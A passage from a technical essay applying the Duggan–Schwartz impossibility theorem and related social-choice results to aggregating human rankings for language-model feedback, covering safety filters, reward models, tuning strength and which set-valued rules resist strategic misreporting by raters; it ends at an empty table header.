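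The combined test doesn't describe how any one person ranks sets. Ianovski and Wilson (2016) illustrate this in *Manipulability of consular election rules* with a voter who ranks six alternatives from a (best) to f (worst). A pessimist gains by moving from {a, e} to {c, d}, and an optimist gains by moving from {c, d} to {b, f}, but both prefer {a, e} to {b, f}. A rule that is strategyproof in this sense has to withstand both kinds of rater, since the developer can't tell in advance which kind the rule will face.

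### The proof

Duggan and Schwartz suppose that a rule meets all four conditions and derive a contradiction. As in many proofs of Gibbard–Satterthwaite, they construct a collective preference from the rule and show that no such preference can exist. Because ties leave this preference incomplete, Duggan and Schwartz use a theorem related to Arrow's that doesn't require a complete collective ranking.

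Non-manipulability enters the proof through a single lemma. Suppose x is in the output and one rater switches from an old ranking to a new one. Two things must then be true of the new output:

- It contains x or something below x in the old ranking. Otherwise, a pessimist who truly held the old ranking would gain by switching.
- It contains x or something above x in the new ranking. Otherwise, an optimist who truly held the new ranking would gain by switching back.

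In particular, a response in the output stays there when a rater moves it to first place.

A top set is a group of responses that every rater ranks above all the others. The output never contains a response outside the top set. The argument starts with any response x in the top set and a profile in which all raters share one ranking with x first. By citizen sovereignty, x is in the output for some profile. If the raters switch from that profile to the shared ranking one at a time, x stays in the output, and by residual resoluteness it is then the only response there.

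Now suppose the output for the original profile included some y from outside the top set. We switch that profile's raters to the shared ranking as well. By the pessimist's half of the lemma, the output after each switch contains y or something the rater had ranked below y, which is also outside the top set. The final output must therefore contain something from outside the top set, which contradicts the output being {x}.

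In the collective preference, x beats y in a profile if the rule returns {x} whenever all raters move x and y into their top two places without changing which of the two they prefer, however they rank the remaining responses. This definition automatically satisfies Arrow's independence condition. Two responses cannot beat each other, but it is possible that neither beats the other.

If a response is the sole output, it beats every other response. Suppose instead that the output is {x} in the original profile but includes y after every rater moves x and y to the top two places, keeping their order. If the raters then return to their original rankings one at a time, at some point one rater's switch reduces the output to {x} by removing some other response, z. By the pessimist's half of the lemma, this rater ranked z above x before the switch, so z must be y, the only response that can be above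 x in that ranking. By the optimist's half, the rater ranks x above y after the switch. This is a contradiction, because the switch doesn't change the rater's order of x and y.

**Unanimity.** If every rater prefers x to y, then x beats y. If every rater also ranks both above all other responses, x beats every other response, so {x} is a top set and the output is {x}.

**No rater is a blocker.** A blocker is a rater who can always stop y from beating x by preferring x to y, even if everyone else prefers y. Since no rater is a dictator, for any given rater there is a profile in which that rater ranks some x first but the output contains another response y. If all the other raters switch to a ranking with y first and x second, y stays in the output. Now suppose the given rater adopts the same ranking with x and y swapped. By the pessimist's half of the lemma, the output still contains y or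 something this rater had ranked below y. That response can't be x, which the rater had ranked first, so it must be y because x and y are now a top set. Residual resoluteness makes y the sole output, so y beats x even though this rater prefers x.

The "beats" relation is transitive, meaning that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. To prove this, Duggan and Schwartz move all three to the top of every ranking, keeping their relative order, so that the output comes from these three. The output cannot include a response that another of the three beats. If it included y, then by the lemma y would stay in the output after z is moved just below x and y in every ranking. But x beats y, so that output must be {x}, which is a contradiction. The same argument excludes z, so x is the sole output. A sole output beats every other response, so x beats z.

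Earlier work, including a 1972 paper by Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein, had shown that no collective preference over three or more options has all these properties. The usual argument uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, for any options x and y, x beats y whenever all its members prefer x to y. By unanimity, all raters together form a decisive group. If everyone in one decisive group prefers x to y and everyone in another prefers y to z, transitivity makes x beat z, even when only the raters in both groups prefer x to z. The overlap of two decisive groups is therefore also decisive, which makes the overlap of all decisive groups the smallest one. Each of its members is a blocker, because if the other raters could overrule that member on even one pair, they would form a decisive group without the member.

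The proof assumes a ban on some manipulations that a developer may not mind. A rater who shrinks the output from {a, b} to {b} hasn't introduced a bad response if both were acceptable. Duggan and Schwartz suggest permitting such contractions and forbidding all other manipulations. They leave open whether the impossibility would still hold, since the step about sole outputs relies on the ban on contractions.

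### Counterexamples and a second version

Residual resoluteness seems the easiest condition to give up, but without it or a replacement, a rule that always returns every response meets the other three conditions. No report can change that rule's output, so the output contains no information about what raters want.

A less trivial escape is to return the favourites of raters 1 and 2. If rater 1 belongs to the majority in the five-rater example and rater 2 to the minority, the output is {a, b}, and burying a has no effect, just as under random dictatorship. Neither rater can improve the best member of the set, which is already their favourite, and neither can remove the other's favourite. This rule also shows why residual resoluteness can't be much weaker. The rule returns a single response whenever all raters agree, so it would satisfy the condition if that covered only full agreement. It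 would also satisfy the condition if two responses were allowed instead of one.

Duggan and Schwartz give another version of the theorem that drops residual resoluteness and strengthens two other conditions. Every response must be the sole output for some profile, and no rater may be a nominator, someone whose favourite is always in the output. With three or more responses, every rule that meets both conditions is manipulable. The rule that outputs the favourites of raters 1 and 2 is no longer an exception, because both raters are nominators.

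The theorem holds only if both conditions are strengthened. The rule that returns the favourites of raters 1 and 2 can make any response the sole output, when both raters rank it first, so it would be a counterexample if the theorem banned only dictators. The paper's other counterexample needs at least four responses, say two direct answers and two cautious ones. It returns rater 1's favourite direct answer and rater 2's favourite cautious one. Neither rater is a nominator, because rater 1's overall favourite may be a cautious answer and rater 2's a direct one. Neither can gain by lying, since each controls only one choice. But the rule always returns two responses, so none is ever the sole output.

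This version is the better known of the two, largely in the form Alan Taylor gave it in 2002. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can manipulate a rule, and each of three or more responses can be its sole output, then the rule has a nominator. Taylor's statement doesn't involve lotteries or utilities, and Ianovski observes that it looks quite different from the original. He shows that the two are equivalent by proving that optimists and pessimists capture every manipulation. Without a nominator, whatever beliefs one assigns to the raters, some rater with some utilities will be able to gain by manipulating the rule.

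If a rule treats all raters alike and one rater is a nominator, then every rater is, so the output must include every rater's favourite. That may be acceptable with five raters, but with 1,000, a single rater with an eccentric favourite would put it in the set.

Ianovski and Wilson proved that always asking for exactly two responses, so that none is ever the sole output, does little to help a developer avoid the theorem. Suppose neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate the rule, and every response belongs to some winning pair. Then either some rater always gets their favourite among the pairs the rule can return, or the rule splits the responses into two separate lists and picks one from each, as in the example of direct and cautious answers. In the second case, if there are at least five responses, one list contains at least three, so by Gibbard–Satterthwaite one rater dictates the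 choice from that list.

### Who holds the power in a strategyproof rule?

*On the manipulation of social choice correspondences* (Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2007) gives an alternative proof of the first version that shows how much the theorem depends on residual resoluteness. Without that condition, any strategyproof rule that can return every outcome still concentrates power in some group of raters. This also holds when raters report preferences over sets, so asking them directly which sets they prefer does not avoid the problem.

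How such a group exercises its power depends on how raters compare sets. Campbell and Kelly assume that raters compare the worst members of two sets first, then the second-worst if the worst are the same, and so on. They report their earlier result that a rule that can return any single response, and sometimes returns more, is strategyproof only if it returns the favourites of a fixed group of raters. The group must have as many members as the largest set the rule ever returns. Returning the favourites of raters 1 and 2 is an example with a group of two. If the output must always contain at least two responses but its size can vary, they find no strategyproof rule that can return every set of the smallest permitted size.

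Even the rule that returns the favourites of raters 1 and 2 is strategyproof only under a generous definition. Suppose rater 1 holds a≻c≻b, valuing a at 1, c at 0.9 and b at 0, and rater 2's favourite is b. If rater 1 reports honestly, the output is {a, b}. If rater 1 falsely reports c as best, it is {b, c}. At even odds, rater 1's expected value is 0.5 from the honest report and 0.45 from the false one. But if rater 1 thinks that a would win a tie with b only one time in ten, while c would win half the time, the honest report's expected value falls to 0.1 and the false one's stays at 0.45. This isn't a manipulation under the Duggan–Schwartz definition, because under some beliefs, such as even odds, no utilities that fit rater 1's ranking make the false report better.

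Fewer rules pass tests that do count such cases. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) describes a 2001 theorem by Barberà, Dutta and Sen about raters who maximise expected utility. If raters may hold their own beliefs about which responses are more likely to win a tie-break, a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must be a dictatorship. If they all consider the members of a set equally likely to win, such a rule outputs the favourites of one or two fixed raters.

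Karmokar and colleagues then let the rule choose at random among sets. If raters may hold their own beliefs about how likely each member of a set is to be selected, only random dictatorships are possible. If they consider the members equally likely, the rule can also draw a pair of raters and return both favourites. Further rules are possible only if there are exactly three responses and at least four raters.

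All these results assume that raters may hold a wide range of rankings. In the earlier example of responses that differ only in length, a set-valued rule can do much better. Suppose five raters' ideals are 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the developer returns the second-shortest and the second-longest, 150 and 300. By misreporting, the rater who wants 200 can only push the two lengths further apart. If four raters share an ideal and the fifth differs, the rule returns only the shared ideal. So any length can be the sole output, and no rater is a nominator.

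In *Strategy-Proof Social Choice Correspondences and Single-Peaked Preferences*, Rodríguez-Álvarez (2025) proves that when voters have single-peaked preferences and consider the members of a set equally likely, a rule is strategyproof and respects unanimity exactly when it combines the outputs of one or two median-type rules that each select a single answer. If voters expect some alternatives to be likelier than others, fewer of these combinations are strategyproof.

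## What do citizen sovereignty and residual resoluteness require of a model?

Duggan and Schwartz wrote about elections and committees, so applying their theorem to a language model requires someone to decide what counts as a response and which responses make up the model's output set, and then to check the theorem's conditions against those choices. The ban on dictators is easy to meet, but a real model might well fail citizen sovereignty or residual resoluteness. A developer might hope that failing either one means the theorem does not apply to the model.

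### Safety filters and citizen sovereignty

Most deployed models seem to fail citizen sovereignty, because developers forbid some responses regardless of how raters rank them. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by letting developers narrow the definition of a reasonable answer with their own safety restrictions. Suppose raters rank a, b, c and a harmful response h, and a filter stops the model from giving h. No profile of rankings puts h in the output, so citizen sovereignty fails for this set of four responses.

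This failure doesn't help the developer, because Duggan and Schwartz showed that the theorem still holds when the rankings include responses the rule can never return, as long as citizen sovereignty holds for the others. Since a, b and c are still attainable, a rule with no dictator that meets residual resoluteness is manipulable with or without the filter. Filtering avoids the theorem only if it leaves fewer than three attainable responses. A refusal counts as a response, so a policy that permits two substantive answers and a refusal still leaves three.

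Even with two attainable responses, whether raters can gain by lying depends on when the filter is applied. In the five-rater example, three raters hold a≻b≻c, two hold b≻a≻c, and the developer forbids c, the evasion. If the developer deletes c from the rankings before counting, the Borda rule becomes a majority vote between a and b, and nobody can gain by lying. If the developer instead computes the scores from the full rankings and deletes c afterwards, a minority rater can report b≻c≻a, which lowers a's score and turns {a} into {a, b}, even though the model never outputs c. For a reward model, the developer would therefore have to remove every comparison involving c from the training data, as well as block c at the end.

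The list of candidates also limits the outcome because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, people cannot select viewpoints that never enter it. In an exercise like OpenAI's, where participants rank four candidates, at most those four responses are attainable through the rankings, which is still enough for the theorem.

### Does near-agreement have to produce a single response?

If four of the five raters rank a≻b≻c and the fifth ranks b≻a≻c, residual resoluteness requires the model to return a single response. A model designed to preserve minority answers would return {a, b} because one rater ranks b first, which violates the condition.

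Duggan and Schwartz concede that residual resoluteness is restrictive with two raters, who may disagree about which response is best, but write that "otherwise we can imagine no objection". This makes sense for an election, where only one candidate can take office and every tie must be resolved, but a set of acceptable responses can include both a and b. Leaving b out disappoints the fifth rater, while including it may do the other four very little harm, so it is reasonable to object to the condition. This objection weakens as the group grows. With 1,000 raters, the condition concerns a single dissenter, and few developers would insist on including that person's favourite.

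Setting a minimum level of support, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, would make the cutoff explicit. Suppose the set contains every response that at least 5% of raters rank first. With three responses, at least one always qualifies. In a group of 20 or fewer raters, the lone dissenter makes up at least 5%, so the rule returns {a, b} and violates residual resoluteness. With 21 or more raters, it returns {a} and satisfies the condition. In large groups, a rule that protects minorities of 5% therefore meets every condition of the theorem except non-manipulability, so it must be manipulable.

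Suppose that out of 1,000 raters, 941 rank a first, 49 rank b first and 10 rank c first. If everyone reports honestly, the output is {a}. If one of the ten holds c≻b≻a, that rater can report b as best instead, which gives b 50 supporters and changes the output to {a, b}. This is a Kelly gain, because the rater prefers b to a. Voters do the same when their favourite has no chance and they vote for a second choice who might win.

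### When are two texts the same response?

Whether an output contains one response or two depends on when two texts count as the same. According to Halpern and colleagues, sampled responses tend to cluster around a few meanings and styles, so one substantive answer can appear in many wordings. If every wording counted separately, a model that worded the same answer slightly differently each time would break residual resoluteness even when all raters agreed, although different wordings of one answer are not a tie. The theorem's conditions therefore make sense for a language model only if the developer groups responses by meaning.

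*NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark for the diversity of model outputs, counts two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. It groups outputs with a classifier trained on 1,000 human judgments of output pairs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* cleaned its dataset of perspectives, which raised the share of samples free of redundant entries from 48% to about 91%. It also lowers the model's reward during training when the model lists near-duplicates.

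Adding a paraphrase can change the outcome even if every rater is honest. Suppose the developer adds b′, a reworded copy of b, to the five-rater example, and all raters rank it directly below b.

| Ranking | Number of raters | Points for a | Points for b | Points for b′ | Points for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a≻b≻b′≻c | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| b≻b′≻a≻c | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

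Adding the copy makes b win, whereas a won by 8 points to 7 without it. Whoever supplies the candidates can therefore help an answer by submitting it twice, even if every rater reports truthfully.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard way of fitting a reward model is sensitive to near-duplicate responses. Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others in the data. In a case study with language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard reward model much more than the reweighted one. Halpern and colleagues caution that the remedy's guarantee depends on how the developer decides which responses count as similar.

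That decision can determine whether the theorem applies. If the developer treats the direct answer a and the cautious answer b as versions of one answer, the five-rater example has only two responses, and majority voting is strategyproof. But the raters then have no say in how cautious the model should be, which was the only thing they disagreed about.

### Everything the model could say

The broadest definition of a model's output set is its support, meaning every response it has some chance of producing. Standard tuning penalises distance from the base model, measured by the KL divergence. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) gives the tuning formula described earlier as the exact optimum under this penalty. The formula's exponential factor is positive for any finite reward, so every response the base model could produce keeps a non-zero probability.

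Tuning can't add responses to the support either. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this from the fact that the penalty is infinite if the tuned model gives any probability to a response that the base model never produces. Leaving the base model unchanged incurs no penalty, so the optimal model never produces such a response. The optimal model's support is therefore the same whatever the raters say.

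Under this definition, the model is an example of the rule that always returns every response, because language models normally calculate the probability of each next word with a formula that never gives exactly zero. The support therefore includes harmful responses, which makes it useless as a guide to what is acceptable. This rule avoids the theorem's conclusion only because it fails residual resoluteness.

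Feedback does change how likely each response is. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the optimal probabilities for two responses. In the notation used earlier, where a larger β means stronger tuning, each probability is proportional to the response's base probability times p^β, where p is the share of raters who prefer that response. The table applies this to a and b when four raters prefer a, one prefers b, and the base model is equally likely to produce either.

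| Tuning strength β | Probability of b | Set with a 1% cutoff | Chance that five samples are all a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | {a, b} | 33% |
| 2 | 5.9% | {a, b} | 74% |
| 4 | 0.4% | {a} | 98% |
| 10 | about 1 in a million | {a} | over 99.99% |

If the developer counts only responses with a probability of at least 1%, this model breaks residual resoluteness at β = 2 and satisfies it at β = 4, even though the raters' reports are the same. A fixed cutoff can also hide the loss of an answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of respondents choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third. A model that gives these answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time looks close to the target because only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but it never gives the third answer.

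Matrenok and colleagues point out that some recent training methods omit the KL penalty. Without it, the optimum puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward, which are the Borda winners under the idealised fit. The support then depends on feedback, and raters can manipulate it just as they can manipulate the Borda rule. Rewarding variety doesn't make the support depend on feedback as long as the penalty remains. Matrenok and colleagues also derive the optimum for training that scores the best of several samples. This optimum again multiplies each base probability by an exponential factor, so the support stays the same as the base model's.

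### Score cutoffs, lists and slates

A developer could instead return every response whose score reaches a fixed cutoff. With five raters and three responses, the Borda scores add up to 15, and in some profiles each response gets exactly 5. Any cutoff above 5 would sometimes leave the set empty. At a cutoff of 5, the rule returns {a, b} even when all five raters rank a≻b≻c, because b's five second places give it a score of 5.

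This rule is manipulable even though it fails residual resoluteness. If one of the five raters reports a≻c≻b, b drops to 4 points and the output shrinks to {a}, which every rater prefers to the larger set. The second version of the theorem implies that such cases exist, because every response can be the sole output and no rater is a nominator (a rater whose favourite is always in the set).

A cutoff relative to the top score never leaves the set empty. Suppose the set contains every response within one point of the highest score. In the original five-rater example, a has 8 points and b has 7, so the rule keeps the minority's answer. With only one dissenter, the scores are 9 and 6, so the output is {a}, as residual resoluteness requires. But the rule can still be manipulated. In the original example, a single majority rater who reports a≻c≻b lowers b from 7 to 6 and removes the minority's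 answer from the set.

A list of fixed length, such as the two highest-scoring responses, never contains just one response, so neither version of the theorem applies. For pairs, a separate impossibility result by Ianovski and Wilson covers much of this gap. They suspect that a similar result holds for longer lists but found many obstacles to proving it. The training data for *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* likewise contains at least five distinct perspectives on every situation, so the model's target is never a single answer. A machine generated those perspectives and people reviewed them, so the target set isn't a function of anyone's rankings.

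A slate of several samples from the model changes from one draw to the next. As the last column of the table shows, all five samples from the weakly tuned model are response *a* only a third of the time, so the model satisfies residual resoluteness only by chance, if at all. Since the slate is random, the relevant theorems are those about lotteries over sets, such as the results of Karmokar and colleagues.

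### Why a harmful favourite can get into the set

Suppose there are at least three possible responses, each can be the sole output, and neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate the rule. The second version of the theorem shows that the rule then has a nominator, a rater whose favourite response is always in the set. Most developers would also want the rule to treat all raters alike, which makes every rater a nominator, so the set must include every rater's favourite.

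To see why, suppose rater 1 is a nominator and rater 2 ranks h first. If the two raters exchange rankings, rater 1 ranks h first, so h must be in the output. But a rule that treats raters alike returns the same output before and after the exchange, so h was already in the output when rater 2 ranked it first.

The response h could be one that everybody else considers harmful. If one person in 1,000 likes it best, a random group of five raters includes such a person about 0.5% of the time, a group of 1,000 about 63% of the time, and a group of 5,000 more than 99% of the time. Consulting more people therefore makes a harmful response more likely to enter the acceptable set, even though it usually makes a result more trustworthy. A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to misreport, but it can't protect the model from raters who honestly want something harmful.

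The developer can block h with a filter, but the filter again has to act before the count. Suppose one rater holds h≻a≻b and the others all rank b first. If the rule collects every rater's favourite and then deletes h, the output is {b}. The first rater can obtain {a, b} by reporting a as best, so filtering late makes the rule manipulable. If the developer deletes h from every ranking first, the rule counts a as this rater's favourite, and an honest report also gives {a, b}. The dilemma remains for the permitted responses. A filter removes only what the developer has thought to forbid, and the set must still include every rater's permitted favourite, however poor the rest of the group thinks it is.

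Without a filter, the developer has to give up something else. Giving some raters more power than others is hard to justify when the aim is to consult the public. The developer could instead ensure that some response can never be the only one in the set, for example by always adding a standard answer. This avoids this version of the theorem but gives the standard answer a permanent place. The remaining option is to accept that some raters will sometimes gain by lying.

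Majority rule leads to the same choice. *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017) notes that a rule that returns only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one cannot have a nominator. In the five-rater example, such a rule returns {a} and leaves out the favourite of two raters. Optimists or pessimists can therefore manipulate any such rule.

### The rule that returns every favourite

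The omninomination rule from social choice theory returns every response that some rater ranks first. It satisfies all the requirements that lead to the dilemma. It treats raters alike, and any response can be the sole output, since a response is returned alone when every rater ranks it first. Neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate it, for the same reasons that they can't manipulate the rule that returns the favourites of raters 1 and 2.

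Duggan and Schwartz describe rules of this kind as "exceedingly irresolute", and Brandt and Lederer (2021) also consider the rule rather indecisive in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*. It gives a response with one supporter the same standing as a response with 999, so it violates residual resoluteness whenever there is a single dissenter, however large the group.

The set of raters' favourites can be quite different from the set required by Overton pluralism, under which a model presents every reasonable answer. Suppose 600 raters hold a≻d≻b≻h, 399 hold b≻d≻a≻h, and one ranks h first. Response d is the compromise from the earlier example, a direct answer that includes the main cautions. If nearly everyone considers a, b and d reasonable and h harmful, the Overton window is {a, b, d}, while the set of favourites is {a, b, h}. The favourites rule therefore includes h, which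 999 raters reject, and omits d, which everybody might accept.

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures that capture these errors. Coverage is the share of human-supported viewpoints that the model's set includes, and validity is the share of the model's set that has human support. In this example, the favourites rule scores two thirds on both. Requiring 5% of first places would remove h and raise validity to 100%, but coverage would stay at two thirds because nobody ranks d first. The 5% rule would also bring back the incentive to abandon a favourite that has no chance of inclusion.

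The polls that Sorensen and colleagues propose avoid the problem with d because they ask people which answers are reasonable instead of which they like best. But if a developer estimates the window from rankings alone, the theorem still applies. If a window treats raters alike and leaves out a lone rater's favourite, it has no nominators. Either it is then manipulable or some responses can never be its only member.

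### Picking one of the favourites

The favourites rule may stop being strategyproof when a later step picks one response from the set. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, show this for picks made in a fixed order of priority. Suppose one rater holds a≻b≻c, four hold c≻a≻b, and a product team picks b if it is in the set, otherwise c, and otherwise a. If all the raters report honestly, the set is {a, c} and the model gives c. If the first rater instead reports b as best, the set becomes {b, c} and the model gives b, which this rater prefers to c.

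Berker and colleagues measure the power of such a lie by how many honest raters with the same preferences would have to join to achieve an equally good result. For the Borda rule with fixed tie-breaking, this number is at most the number of responses minus two, so one extra rater is always enough when there are three responses. For the favourites rule, no number is enough. In the example, the set is still {a, c} and the team still picks c however many such raters join the first one.

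This is consistent with the rule's strategyproofness under the Duggan–Schwartz definition, which counts a misreport as a manipulation only if it could benefit the rater whatever the odds of each response being chosen from the two sets. A rater who knows the order of priority knows exactly which response will win. Developers who want to preserve protection against manipulation would have to keep raters uncertain about the final choice, which is hard to reconcile with telling people how their feedback will be used.

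Picking at random, with equal odds, among the raters' favourite responses doesn't restore the protection either. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) studies a rule that does this unless more than half of the raters share a favourite. The rule is strategyproof only for raters with certain utilities. Suppose a rater holds a≻b≻c≻h and values a at 1, b at 0.9 and the other two at 0. The other raters' favourites are a, c and h, and no response has a majority. If the rater reports honestly, a, c and h are equally likely, and the rater's expected utility is about 0.33. If the rater reports b as best, b joins the set and a stays in it because other raters favour it, so the expected utility rises to 0.475.

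The incentive to manipulate disappears if the model gives each response with a probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first, because the procedure is then a random dictatorship. In the example with 1,000 raters, the model would give h once in 1,000 responses on average. That rate may be tolerable if h is only clumsy, but hardly if it is dangerous.

### How much depends on optimists and pessimists?

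The dilemma also depends on what counts as a manipulation. Brandt and Lederer point out that results like the Duggan–Schwartz theorem assume that someone with preferences a≻b≻c would lie to change {a, c} into {b}. A pessimist, who judges a set by its worst response, would do this, but possibly no actual rater thinks that way.

Other rules are strategyproof under a more cautious test, which counts a misreport only when it yields a Kelly gain. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) describes one for raters with strict rankings. If every rater ranks the same response first, the rule returns only that response. Otherwise, it returns the responses with the most and second-most first places, including any that tie for second. If four raters rank a first and one ranks b first, it returns {a, b}, so it keeps the minority's answer. The rule has no nominators,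 so one rater's harmful favourite isn't automatically included.

Pessimists can still manipulate the rule. Suppose four raters rank a first, two rank b first and two rank c first, and the output is {a, b, c}. If one of the four holds a≻b≻c but reports b as best, a and b have three first places each, c has two, and the output becomes {a, b}. A pessimist with this ranking gains because c is gone. It isn't a Kelly gain, because the final choice might have been a from the old set and could be b from the new one.

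## Which set-valued rules resist manipulation by cautious raters?

A cautious rater, who doesn't know how one response will be picked from the set, might lie only if lying could not lead to a worse result than honesty would. If every rater is this cautious, several rules that fail the Duggan–Schwartz test become strategyproof, and some of them usually return a single response.

### Three ways to compare sets

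A Kelly gain requires every member of the new set to be at least as good as every member of the old one. For a rater who holds a≻b≻c, moving from {a, b} to {a} is a Kelly gain, but moving from {a, b, c} to {a, b} is not, even though it removes the worst response. In *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) note that a Kelly gain is impossible between two sets that share more than one response. Karmokar and colleagues describe a stricter version in which every member of the new set must be strictly better than every member of the old one, so even moving from {a, b} to {a} is not a gain.

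Brandt and Brill, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, compare Kelly's standard with two that count more changes as gains:

- **Fishburn gain:** every response that enters the set is better than everything in the old set, and every response that leaves is worse than everything in the new set.
- **Gärdenfors gain:** if one set contains the other, the test is the same as Fishburn's. Otherwise, every response that enters only has to be better than every response that leaves.

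| Change, for a rater who holds a≻b≻c | Kelly gain | Fishburn gain | Gärdenfors gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} to {a} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {a, b, c} to {a, b} | No | Yes | Yes |
| {a, c} to {a, b} | No | No | Yes |
| {a, b, c} to {b} | No | No | No |

Three responses can form seven nonempty sets, which make 21 pairs. Kelly's standard ranks 14 of these pairs, Fishburn's ranks 16 and Gärdenfors's ranks 18. The three pairs that Gärdenfors's standard leaves unranked are {b} against {a, c}, {b} against {a, b, c}, and {a, c} against {a, b, c}. In each, the rater has to weigh b against a mix of a better response and a worse one.

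The more pairs a standard leaves unranked, the more rules can meet it. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) studies raters who have a least favourite point on a scale and prefer responses further from it. If these raters can compare all intervals of a given length, a strategyproof rule must choose an interval at one end of the scale. If they leave some pairs of intervals unranked, the rule can also choose an interval in the middle, because raters may be unable to compare the two end intervals.

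### What the rater believes about the final choice

Kelly's standard suits raters who know nothing about the lottery that will pick from the set. Fishburn's suits raters who expect a consistent choice but don't know what it will be. Suppose a product team picks from the set using its own fixed ranking, and a rater prefers a to b and b to c. Shrinking the set from {a, b, c} to {a, b} can't hurt this rater. If the team would have picked a or b, it still picks the same response, and if it would have picked c, the rater now gets something better. Changing the set from {a, c} to {a, b} can hurt the rater, because a team that ranks b first and a second would switch from a to b.

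Under Gärdenfors's standard, this last move is a gain because a belongs to both sets and b is better than c. The rationale is that people can ignore whatever two options have in common. Brandt and Brill know of no lottery-based interpretation that supports the standard.

Fishburn's standard also fits raters who think each response has a fixed but unknown weight and is picked with probability proportional to that weight. This is similar to the strongly tuned model described earlier, which keeps the base model's odds between tied responses. In that idealised case, Fishburn gains are the right test if the model samples from the acceptable set at the base odds and raters don't know those odds. If raters know the odds, some will want to lie even without a Fishburn gain.

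In *Group-Strategyproof Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, Brandt concedes that Kelly's standard is more debatable in positive results than in impossibility theorems, because a guarantee of honesty is weaker if it relies on raters' caution, while an impossibility is more striking if even very cautious raters would lie. Brandt suggests that an independent chair or a black box might make the final choice unpredictable enough to justify that caution, but leaves open whether anyone can build such a device.

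### The three-rater cycle

The three cautious standards and the Duggan–Schwartz test give different results in the earlier example, where three raters hold a≻b≻c, b≻c≻a and c≻a≻b. The Condorcet rule returns the Condorcet winner, or every response if there is none. Under this rule, the first rater can change the outcome from {a, b, c} to {b} by reporting b≻a≻c. A pessimist gains from this lie because it removes c, but it doesn't count as a gain under any of the cautious standards because it also removes a, the rater's favorite.

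No other lie gives this rater a Kelly gain. The honest output already contains a, the rater's favourite, so only {a} would be a Kelly gain. The rater can't get {a} by lying, because the other two raters both prefer c to a and outvote this one.

The same kind of argument shows that the Condorcet rule never allows a Kelly gain when rankings are strict. A misreport could change the output in three ways:

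- **From every response to {y}:** this is a Kelly gain only if y is the rater's favourite. The honest report already ranked y first, so y would have won without the lie.
- **From {x} to every response:** this is a Kelly gain only if x is the rater's least favourite. The honest report already ranked x last and x still won, so the rater can't stop it.
- **From {x} to {y}:** this is a Kelly gain only if the rater prefers y to x. The honest report already supported y against x, and y lost.

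### Set-monotonicity

Many rules are safe in this way because they are set-monotonic, which means that the output set stays the same whenever a rater lowers a response outside it. Brandt and Brill cite Brandt's theorem that no rater can obtain a Kelly gain by misreporting under a set-monotonic rule. No joint misreport can give every member of a group a Kelly gain either.

To see why, suppose a lie changes the output from X to Y and is a Kelly gain. Let m be the member of Y that the rater truly likes least. Then X contains nothing truly better than m. Construct a third ranking with m and everything truly better than m at the top, in the order of the false report, and everything truly worse than m below them, in the true order.

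Switching from the true ranking to the third ranking rearranges only m and the responses above it. Among these, only m can belong to X, and m can only rise, so every response that falls is outside X and the output stays X. Switching from the false report to the third ranking lowers or rearranges only responses worse than m, all of which are outside Y, so the output stays Y. But one profile can't have two outputs, so the false report can't have succeeded.

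A rule can also pass Kelly's test just by returning large sets. Suppose a developer has four candidate responses and always drops the one with the lowest Borda score, using a fixed order to break ties. Any two different sets of three share two responses, so no rater can make a Kelly gain. But raters can influence which candidate the developer drops, and one whose ranking is a≻b≻c≻d might well lie to turn {a, b, d} into {a, b, c}, which would be a Gärdenfors gain.

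### Rules based on majority votes

Several rules that are more selective also prevent Kelly gains. They use only the majority vote between each pair of responses. One response beats another if more raters prefer it, and an odd number of raters avoids ties.

- **Top cycle:** the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it.
- **Uncovered set:** a response x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The uncovered set contains every response that no other response covers.
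- **Bipartisan set:** two players each secretly name a response, and the player whose response wins the majority vote gains a point from the other. The bipartisan set contains every response that a player names with positive probability in equilibrium.

We can compare these rules by adding a response d to the three-rater cycle, directly below c in every ranking. The rankings become a≻b≻c≻d, b≻c≻d≻a and c≻d≻a≻b. All three raters prefer c to d, but the top cycle contains all four responses, because d beats a, a beats b and b beats c. The uncovered set leaves out d, because c beats d and also beats a, the only response that d beats. The bipartisan set also leaves out d, because the players do best by naming a, b and c a third of the time each, as in rock-paper-scissors.

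The table also includes the favourites rule discussed earlier and the Pareto rule, both of which use more than majority votes. The Pareto rule excludes a response only if all raters prefer the same alternative to it. *Manipulation and the Pareto Rule* (Feldman, 1979) was one of the first papers to report that a rule of this kind is nonmanipulable in important ways. The last column gives the results that Brandt and Brill collect for strict rankings, plus the result for the uncovered set from Brandt and Lederer and from *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*.

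| Rule | Output in the original five-rater example | Output in the cycle with d | Gains it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
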